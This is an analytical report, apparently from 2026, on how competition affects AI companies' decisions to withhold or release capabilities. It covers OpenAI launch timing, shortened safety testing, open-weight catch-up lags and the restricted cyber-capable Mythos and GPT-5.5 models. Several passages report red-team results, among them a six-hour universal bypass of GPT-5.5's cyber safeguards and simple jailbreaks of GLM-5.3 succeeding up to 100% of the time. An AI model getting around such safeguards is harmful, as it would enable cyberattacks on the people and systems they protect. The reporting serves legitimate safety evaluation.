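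Clearview is a poor explanation for Meta's reversal, since it had been selling face search for years before Meta began discussing Name Tag. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly wanted the feature to set the company's glasses apart from other devices. If so, Meta was trying to get ahead of competitors, as in a pre-emption game, rather than catch up with one.

### Four factors compared

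Four differences between the cases might explain why restraint lasted longer in some than in others: how close the capability was to the incumbent's main revenue, how much legal liability it carried, whether people would trace harm to the company, and whether users would switch to a rival. The ratings below are rough.

| Case | Close to main revenue | Legal liability | Harm traceable | Users would switch | After rivals launched |
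|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Fairly | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Wider access within six weeks, already under way |
| Imagen | No | Uncertain | Yes | Few | Small demonstrations, then broad access after 17 months |
| Sora | Fairly | Moderate | Yes | Yes | General release after six months |
| Voice cloning | No | Moderate to high | Yes | Few | Mostly restricted access |
| Face search | No | Very high | Yes | Few | No release of a search for strangers |

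The risk of losing customers to a rival is the explanation that best fits the outcomes. OpenAI sold its models directly, and anyone who wanted pictures or videos could buy them elsewhere. Few people would have left Facebook because it couldn't identify strangers, or given up Microsoft's office software because it couldn't copy a voice. By holding back, Facebook and Microsoft gave up only the sales they might have made in a new market.

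Closeness to revenue explains the pattern nearly as well. The most useful comparison is within Google, because it holds the company and the period roughly constant, which few others do. In 2022 Google was withholding both LaMDA and Imagen, and it worried about bias and harmful output in both. It opened Bard to the public sixteen weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, which threatened its search business. Broad access to Imagen took more than four times as long after the release of Stable Diffusion, which threatened no large part of Google's income. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT attracted far more attention and Imagen had its own problems with depicting people.

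Legal liability explains the face-search case well, especially the contrast between Clearview and the companies it copied from. It explains image generators less well, because their legal position was unsettled for everyone in 2022. Traceability explains none of the differences between incumbents, because people could trace harm to the company in all five cases. It may still help explain why well-known companies were more cautious than start-ups, which had less reputation to lose.

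Five cases are too few to show which factors matter. Even if each factor were only a yes or no, there would be 16 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most five. Switching and closeness to revenue also vary together in these cases, so their effects can't be separated. Anyone rating the cases already knows how they ended, which makes it easy to find a pattern. And Sora's delay seems to have depended partly on a shortage of computing power, which isn't one of the four factors.

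## Release dates as evidence, 2024 to 2026

Some of the judgments about chatbots and image generators relied on the time between launches, such as the sixteen weeks between the launch of ChatGPT and the opening of Bard. Such a gap is informative when comparable launches are rare. By 2025, several developers were each releasing a new model every month or two, so almost any release came soon after another developer's.

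### How often launches coincide by chance

Suppose a company has four rivals, each of which launches a model at random, once every 60 days on average. The expected number of rival launches in any 14 days is 4 × 14/60, or 0.93, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.93), or 61%. So even if the company ignores its rivals, about 61% of its releases will come within 14 days after a rival's launch. Including rival launches in the 14 days after each release raises the figure to 85%.

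This makes a close launch weak evidence of a reaction. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a release was a reaction, and assumes that a reaction always comes within 14 days of a rival's launch. Finding a launch in that window should raise the probability of a reaction from 50% to only 62%.

A shorter gap is stronger evidence, because the chance that one of the four rivals launches the next day is about 6%. But people notice striking coincidences and forget the releases that had none. Five companies releasing at this rate make about 30 releases a year, so about two of those would come a day before a rival's by chance.

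Real launches aren't independent, either. Companies may finish models at similar times because they all got the same new chips, or hurry to launch before the same holidays. These shared causes produce clusters of launches even when no company is reacting to another.

AI launches became crowded together, according to release dates collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Between November 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each within 14 days of an earlier launch by another developer. GPT-5.2 came out ten days after DeepSeek-V3.2, but journalists linked it to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released 23 days before it. A rule that matched each release to launches in the previous 14 days would therefore have linked GPT-5.2 to DeepSeek and missed Google, the likelier rival. GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day as Anthropic's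 Claude Opus 4.6, so neither company can have built its model in response to the other's launch.

Release dates therefore need supporting evidence about companies' plans. Reporters found such evidence in three cases between 2024 and 2025. What each case shows depends on exactly what changed, because a company may move a date, cut a price or add a feature without releasing anything it had decided to withhold.

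### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cites sources who said OpenAI knew Google would present new AI features and a model with similar capabilities, and chose the date to draw attention away from them. Safety staff asked Murati for more time, but she told them the date couldn't change. OpenAI disputed this account and said only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

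The sources explained why OpenAI picked 13 May but not when it would have launched otherwise. In a lawsuit against the company, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that Altman brought the deadline forward to compete with Google, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The suit puts the original date in late 2024, according to Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*. If so, the launch moved by about half a year, much more than in either of the other cases.

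No court has tested that claim, and other evidence makes a change of that size less certain. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* dates the first access for outside testers to early March 2024. That date fits a plan to launch in spring or summer at least as well as a plan to launch late in the year, which remains possible because OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4. A later complaint, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), also alleges that competition led Altman to rush the model out, but it quotes the same anonymous employee as an earlier Washington Post article, so it adds less evidence than it seems to.

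The launch also changed what customers paid. *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) described GPT-4o as faster and cheaper than the model it replaced, and OpenAI opened some paid features to free users. It is unclear whether Google influenced those decisions.

There is little sign that OpenAI had been withholding GPT-4o before it set the launch date. It was still testing the model, and after the launch it held back some features, including the new voice function, for further safety work. The case looks like the pre-emption game, since Google hadn't launched yet.

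### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model much like OpenAI's o1. A week later, technology shares fell sharply. Altman called the model impressive and wrote, "We will pull up some releases," according to BGR. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI had moved up the release because of R1.

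Altman's statement and the release eleven days after R1 are weaker evidence of cause and effect than they seem on their own, because OpenAI already planned to release o3-mini around then. It had presented the model in December and said it could be out by the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman said the company had finalised a version and would release it in about a couple of weeks, as BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* pointed out shortly before the launch. The model came out exactly two weeks after his announcement. Wired may still be right that OpenAI moved the date, but probably only by days.

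The evidence on price and features is mixed. Altman said on 23 January that free users would get o3-mini, and on 26 January that paying subscribers would get 100 queries a day. R1 was already out, so it may have influenced both decisions, but the fall in share prices came too late to have done so. In February OpenAI began showing users a fuller summary of o3-mini's reasoning, though it kept the raw text private. This is the closest case to a release of something withheld, because OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning partly for competitive advantage, and R1 showed its reasoning to everyone.

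R1's launch did not prompt OpenAI to release its most capable announced model, the full version of o3, which it had also presented in December. TweakTown's *Sam Altman backpedals on release of o3, shortly after de-hyping 'superintelligence' claims* reports that Altman said in February that OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. OpenAI later changed course and released o3 on 16 April, twelve weeks after R1.

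DeepSeek's clearest influence may have been on open weights. At the end of January, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a new strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August. It scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. OpenAI had been selling access to o3-mini, which scored 141.6, since January, and it released GPT-5, which scored 150, two days after gpt-oss-120b. So the open-weight release gave people a new way to get about the same level of capability that OpenAI had made public half a year earlier.

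### Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to postpone advertising in ChatGPT and focus on improving the models, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December, four weeks after GPT-5.1.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it to 9 December under competitive pressure, according to a report by The Verge that techyes reposted. However, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that OpenAI's code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason it came that week, and that the company had worked on the model for many months (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Kahn inferred that OpenAI had finished the model before the code red, because selected customers had already been testing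 it for several weeks.

Most of this evidence is consistent, since OpenAI could have had a nearly finished model in November and still launched it sooner because of Google. If the original plan was for later in December, the launch came forward by 20 days at most. According to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*, some employees wanted to postpone the launch to improve the model further, which also suggests that OpenAI chose the date. The reassigned staff and postponed advertising are better evidence of a reaction than the release date, since Simo confirmed that the company had moved resources to ChatGPT.

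No public evidence suggests that OpenAI was withholding GPT-5.2 because of risk. OpenAI had let outside customers use the model for several weeks, as a company does when it is preparing to sell one.

| Rival's launch | Change of date | Change of price, feature or plan | Withheld capability released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's conference, May 2024 | GPT-4o timed to come a day earlier, which OpenAI denies | Paid features opened to free users, perhaps for other reasons | None; some features held back after launch |
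| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | o3-mini perhaps a few days earlier | Fuller summaries of reasoning; later an open-weight model | Part of the hidden reasoning; the full o3 waited until April |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | GPT-5.2 earlier by 20 days at most, which OpenAI disputes | Staff moved to ChatGPT and advertising postponed | None known |

Before ChatGPT appeared, Google and Anthropic had decided not to offer LaMDA and the first Claude to the public. In these later cases, OpenAI was already preparing a release, and its rivals affected the last stage, when much of the safety testing happens.

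### Shorter safety tests

GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that staff had one week for those checks. Kahn and colleagues' sources said staff had nine days and that some worked more than 20 hours a day. Before the tests began, the company had invited employees to a launch party.

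OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". In April, he and company leaders had agreed that if the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already checked. This sensible precaution let the company keep its date without releasing a model that had failed, but it didn't help with problems that the tests missed. Kahn and colleagues report that, after the launch, a safety researcher found that the model might exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasiveness. OpenAI attributed that result to a flaw in the test.

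OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future. In April 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarises the story and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless. The model was o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved described less thorough tests and too few resources, and said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

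The time a company holds a model is weak evidence of how long anyone tested the version that customers receive. A developer can keep training a model after announcing it, and evaluators may get the final version only at the end. So although OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before releasing it, evaluators may have had much less time with the final version.

Shorter testing isn't always worse. Evaluators can automate work they once did by hand, and the preparedness team held practice runs before GPT-4o arrived so that it could start at once. GPT-4 also sets a high standard for testing time, because OpenAI had no close competitor then. The complaints carry weight mainly because they came from people doing the tests.

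Pressure to release also came from investors. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 over the objections of staff who thought it wasn't ready, and Kahn and colleagues' source attributed the hurry largely to a funding round. Altman wanted to show investors that OpenAI still led the field. Two members of the board's safety committee replied that the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluation. Investors compare companies, so competition mattered too, but no particular rival launch set the date.

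According to Fortune (2025), Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, which describes a model's tests and limitations, although it had pledged to the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for major models. Google may have run the tests, but outsiders can't check without the card.

No comparable count of testing days appears to exist for models released in 2026. Government-ordered delays would make such a count harder to interpret, because a longer wait might no longer be the company's choice.

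### How long models wait

For a few models, public records show both the general release date and an earlier date by which some version of the model existed.

| Model | Earlier date | What happened then | General release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | OpenAI finished training | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Sora | 15 February 2024 | OpenAI presented it | 9 December 2024 | 298 days |
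| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | Outside testers got early versions | 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announced it | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| o3-mini | 17 January 2025 | Altman said a version was final | 31 January 2025 | 14 days |

These intervals shouldn't be averaged or read as a trend, because they start at different stages. o3-mini's wait would triple to six weeks if counted from its first presentation in December. For o1, Redwood Research counted ten months of secrecy, while Kahn and colleagues' source said Altman pushed for a release almost as soon as OpenAI had trained the model. Both can be true if Redwood Research was counting from an early version. GPT-5.2 can't go in the table because "several weeks" doesn't give an exact date.

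All five models are from OpenAI. Its dates are easier to find because it announces products early and gets a lot of press coverage. Other developers may wait for longer or shorter periods without outsiders knowing.

#### Why announced delays look cautious

Outsiders usually learn of a delay because the company chose to announce it, and a company that waits for safety reasons has more to gain from saying so. A company that is keeping a model for its own research, or is short of computing power, may prefer not to announce the delay.

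Suppose developers delay 100 models, 20 of them for safety and 80 for other reasons. If they announce 80% of the safety delays and 10% of the others, the public learns of 16 safety delays and 8 others. Two-thirds of the announced delays are for safety, compared with one-fifth of all delays.

In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai postponed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that as far as they knew, this was the first time a Chinese company had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Other Chinese companies may have held weights back before without explaining why, and any list built from announcements would miss those delays.

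This bias also affects what release dates can show about responses to rivals' launches. If a company secretly withholds a model and then releases it a week after a competitor's launch, the release looks like any other new product. The cases where companies abandon restraint fastest may therefore be the hardest to find. Release dates also leave out models that companies have not released, such as Anthropic's Model 2, which makes the typical wait look shorter than it is.

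### How quickly others catch up

Withholding a capability can keep it from the public only until a rival matches it. Researchers have the best measurements of that delay for open-weight models, which matter most for marginal risk.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a lag of 177 days.

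The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. It has grown by a day each day since, and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. Measuring the lag on release day therefore makes open models look closer than they usually are.

Epoch AI avoids this by averaging. It compared the best open-weight model with earlier proprietary ones for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. To allow for error in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older proprietary model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag was six months.

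Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

Other tests suggest a wider gap. *How far behind are open models?* found lags of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests.

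Many decisions to withhold depend more on cybersecurity ability than on general ability. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The low end came from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw. The high end came from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The two estimates used different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap had started to widen.

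When an open model catches up, its safeguards may also be weaker. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple ways of getting around GLM-5.3's safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards rarely interfered with its tests of earlier open-weight models.

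#### What these lags leave out

All these estimates start from the release of a proprietary model, although its developer may have had the capability much earlier. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind on the day of its release, which is the time since OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024. If OpenAI had kept o1 secret for ten months before releasing it, its real lead over R1 may have been closer to fourteen months, or somewhat less if the early version was weaker.

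A withheld capability could also take longer to match than a released one, because competitors can't train their models on its outputs and may not know it exists. However, the lag for open weights doesn't apply to closed rivals, which can catch up much faster. GPT-5.2 matched Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index 23 days after Google's release, scoring 153.7 against 153.5. An incumbent that withholds a capability may therefore face a commercial rival within weeks, while an unrestricted open-weight equivalent may take several months.

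### Better evidence

Settling the question with release dates alone would take a long time. Suppose reacting to rivals raises the share of a company's releases that come within 14 days of a rival's launch from 61% to 80%. A researcher would need about 47 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company that releases a model every 60 days would take almost eight years to release that many.

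A dated launch plan from before the rival's announcement would be far more useful than a release date alone, especially with later versions showing when the company changed it and why. Any change would still need to be compared with the company's changes at other times, because planned dates move for other reasons too. The Verge noted that OpenAI's also shift because of development problems and server capacity. If a company's planned releases moved an average of eight days earlier after a rival's launch and three days later in other periods, the eleven-day difference would be a reasonable first estimate of the rival's effect.

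Surprise launches would give the cleanest comparison, because a company can't set its own date around a launch it doesn't expect. Google announces its conference in advance, so other companies can plan around it, and the order of events is then weak evidence of who influenced whom.

To show that a rival ended a company's restraint, researchers would also need a record of why the company was holding the model back. The most useful documents would be dated safety assessments and lists of the tests still to be done. Releasing the model soon after a rival's launch with those tests unfinished would be much stronger evidence than a gap of only a few days between the two launches. The lawsuits over GPT-4o could make some of these documents public, since the plaintiffs' case depends on when OpenAI changed its plans and what testing it cut.

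## Mythos, GPT-5.5 and Astra: cyber capabilities withheld in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a model whose hacking ability they considered too dangerous for an ordinary release. Both companies said what they were waiting for, which makes these cases easier to check than most earlier ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | For everyone | For selected users |
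|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Nothing new | Mythos Preview |
| 14 April | OpenAI | Nothing new | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| 23 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 with safeguards | GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions |
| 7 May | OpenAI | Nothing new | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | Astra's advanced cyber functions |

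### From Mythos Preview to GPT-5.5

Anthropic accidentally revealed Mythos in late March, when a draft blog post leaked from a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. On 7 April the company announced Mythos Preview and limited access to defenders. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

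Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The company had no plans to make the model generally available, but it wanted to offer equally capable models to everyone eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

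A week later, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public GPT-5.4 model that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled software. Only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers received access. Simon Willison (2026), commenting under the same title, read it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. The timing is consistent with that reading, and the leak had given OpenAI about three weeks' notice. However, OpenAI had started the access programme in February and presented the new version as preparation for its own stronger models. If Anthropic did influence the date, the result was wider access to a restricted model, since GPT-5.4 itself was already public.

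OpenAI also said on 14 April that it expected safeguards like its existing ones to be enough for the more powerful models it was about to release. It released GPT-5.5 nine days later and opened it to software developers the day after that (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). Under the company's Preparedness Framework, GPT-5.5 had "High" cyber capability but fell short of "Critical", the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. When OpenAI ran the model for days at a time against widely used, hardened software, the model found promising leads but never produced a complete, working exploit of critical severity.

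### Did GPT-5.5 close the gap?

At first, GPT-5.5 seemed to match Mythos Preview. AISI tests models on 95 self-contained hacking exercises and on long attacks against simulated networks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of attempts at the expert exercises and Mythos Preview on 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three.

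But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, saved partway through development. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version, and the gap reopened.

| AISI results | Mythos Preview, expert exercises | GPT-5.5, expert exercises | Mythos Preview, 32-step attack | GPT-5.5, 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Mythos test, April | 73% | Not tested | 3 of 10 | Not tested |
| Pre-release test, as OpenAI reported it | Not given | 66.7% | Not given | 1 of 10 |
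| First comparison | 68.6% | 71.4% | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Newer Mythos checkpoint, May | Not given | Not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The 73% comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Results for a single model varied considerably between reports, with GPT-5.5 going from one success in ten attempts to three on the same simulated network. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded six times, but that is weak evidence by itself that it was better than GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it, so the two results together are stronger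 evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it estimated that the version of Mythos Preview given to Glasswing partners was seven months ahead of the trend measured since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). At the trend's pace, the best models would have reached GPT-5.5's level in late July and Mythos Preview's in early November. By these central estimates, GPT-5.5 was about three and a half months of progress behind Mythos Preview, but the intervals overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller.

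Much of the jump for Mythos Preview came from just four sources: AISI's simulations, a test that Anthropic built, and two new tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, whose development Anthropic supported. Nobody has shown that these tests favour Anthropic's models, but I expect a sceptic would put more weight on AISI's results. On another demanding test, run by the security company Irregular, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of attempts and GPT-5.5 completed 26%, which is close to a tie.

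#### How unequal models get equal scores

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum. It can then show that these models are good, but not which is best. Suppose one model solves 99% of easy tasks and 20% of very hard ones, while another solves 99% and 60%. On a test with 95 easy tasks and five very hard ones, they score about 95% and 97%. On a test with 50 of each, they score about 60% and 80%.

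AISI had this problem with its longest exercises, which take human experts at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process. Some tasks also have faults that make them impossible, so the highest possible score can be below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks in one popular benchmark described the vulnerability too vaguely.

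The two models may also have been closer in some skills than in others. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit, or turning the flaw into something an attacker can use. It considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but it found no unsaturated public test of finding vulnerabilities in source code. The 21 organisations it tracked recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than their 2025 average. Some of that rise must reflect the sudden spending by Anthropic and others on finding them. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

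#### What the public actually received

Test scores also overstate what GPT-5.5's launch gave to attackers. AISI had access to a version that refused fewer requests, while the version ordinary customers got blocks many. This affects the marginal risk of releasing a withheld model. If two models are equally capable and the rival's safeguards stop 90% of misuse, its launch enables a tenth of the harm that an unrestricted release would. An incumbent that then released its own model without safeguards could add most of the remaining harm.

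The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

GPT-5.5 therefore narrowed the gap without clearly closing it, and OpenAI restricted the public version in ways that made it less useful to attackers. Its release was a weaker reason to release Mythos Preview than the first headlines implied. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out on 13 May that GPT-5.5 was generally available, and The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution. Both relied on the comparison with the early checkpoint.

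### What Glasswing achieved

Anthropic withheld the model to give defenders a head start, so the value of the delay depends on how they used it. After about a month, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

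Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and repairs there went much more slowly.

| Stage, by 22 May | High- or critical-severity vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

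Human labour limited the pace of repairs, because someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and report it, and a volunteer often has to write the repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company expected more fixes soon, since it gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and said it had probably missed repairs that nobody had announced.

About five months into the project, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, found that progress was still slow. Of the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed, 2,736 had reached its public ledger and 202 were marked as fixed, or 0.8% of all findings and about 7% of those in the ledger. The 26,153 total appears to continue the open-source count, which was 23,019 across all severities in May. If so, it excludes what partners fixed in their own code and includes many minor or unconfirmed findings.

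Large companies with their own engineers evidently gained a lot from the head start. Open-source projects gained much less, and keeping the AI model restricted for longer would have helped them only if more people had been available to write patches. Landolt and colleagues' model allows for slow patching, but its defender has only one or two flaws to fix. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

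#### The critics

*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, accepted that withholding the model was evidence of seriousness. But Schneier and Lie complained that Anthropic had published its successes without the number of false alarms, so outsiders couldn't judge the decision. They also objected to a private company deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. They argued that fifty organisations can't replace the knowledge of people who work on medical devices, industrial controls or regional banking systems.

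Anthropic partly answered the first complaint in May, when it reported that about 91% of the serious findings people had checked were real. But people had checked only 28% of the findings the model rated as serious, and the figures come from Anthropic and firms working with it.

By June, Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was simply untrue that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. There is some support for that claim. The security company Aisle reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI also thinks earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. But the criticism doesn't apply to developing exploits, which is at least as important to an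 attacker and where the evidence for a large advance is much better.

Publicity and caution can go together. Anthropic got enormous attention for a product most people couldn't buy, but it also gave up sales and offered free use of an expensive model.

### Why Anthropic released Fable 5

On 22 May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. It released Fable 5 to the public 18 days later, saying its safeguards had become robust enough over the previous few months. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, told Nolan that it released the model "now" largely because it was more confident in those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

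A fair amount of evidence supports this explanation. In April, before GPT-5.5 was released publicly, Anthropic had made better safeguards its condition for a general release. By 9 June it had new classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests, and in its tests they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Those tests didn't include attempts to get around the classifiers, but Anthropic also offered outsiders rewards for finding a method that would defeat the safeguards generally. Over 1,000 hours of testing produced none. AISI made progress towards one in a short testing period, so the company launched with a known weakness that it considered manageable.

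The competitive explanation rests mainly on timing. At the launch, GPT-5.5 had been on sale for 47 days, and Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted how quickly the company had moved from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to offering a public version. No participant has said, and no document states, that GPT-5.5 changed the date, and Anthropic has not published an earlier launch plan to compare with the actual launch.

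Anthropic admitted to hurrying, saying its priority was to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". As a result, the public model redirected most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker one, including many harmless questions. Anthropic could have waited a few more weeks and launched a better product. Fear of losing customers could well explain the earlier date, but so could preparations for a stock market listing.

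Computing power could also have affected the timing. The Decoder mentioned critics who attributed the slow rollout of Mythos more to a shortage of computing power than to ethics. Anthropic charged 60% less for Fable 5 than for Mythos Preview, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the newer model was cheaper to run. Anthropic also planned to wait until it had enough capacity before making Fable 5 a standard part of subscriptions again.

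The best clue to GPT-5.5's effect on Anthropic is what the company kept back. Anthropic blocked Mythos's hacking ability in Fable 5 and gave only Glasswing partners the version of Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. It could have released that ability too if it had decided that GPT-5.5 made withholding it pointless. The capabilities it made public on 9 June were in programming, office work and science, where it competes with OpenAI for ordinary customers. Competition may well have affected when Anthropic released those, but I see no good evidence that it lowered the safeguards on the dangerous hacking ability.

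### Anthropic's forecast about its rivals

Anthropic predicted on 7 April that it would "not be long" before capabilities like those of Mythos Preview spread. On 22 May it said that many AI companies would soon develop equally capable models. It made the first prediction before GPT-5.5 launched, so that prediction wasn't an excuse invented afterwards. But "soon" is too vague to test strictly, and a company that expects to release a model has an interest in saying that others will have one anyway.

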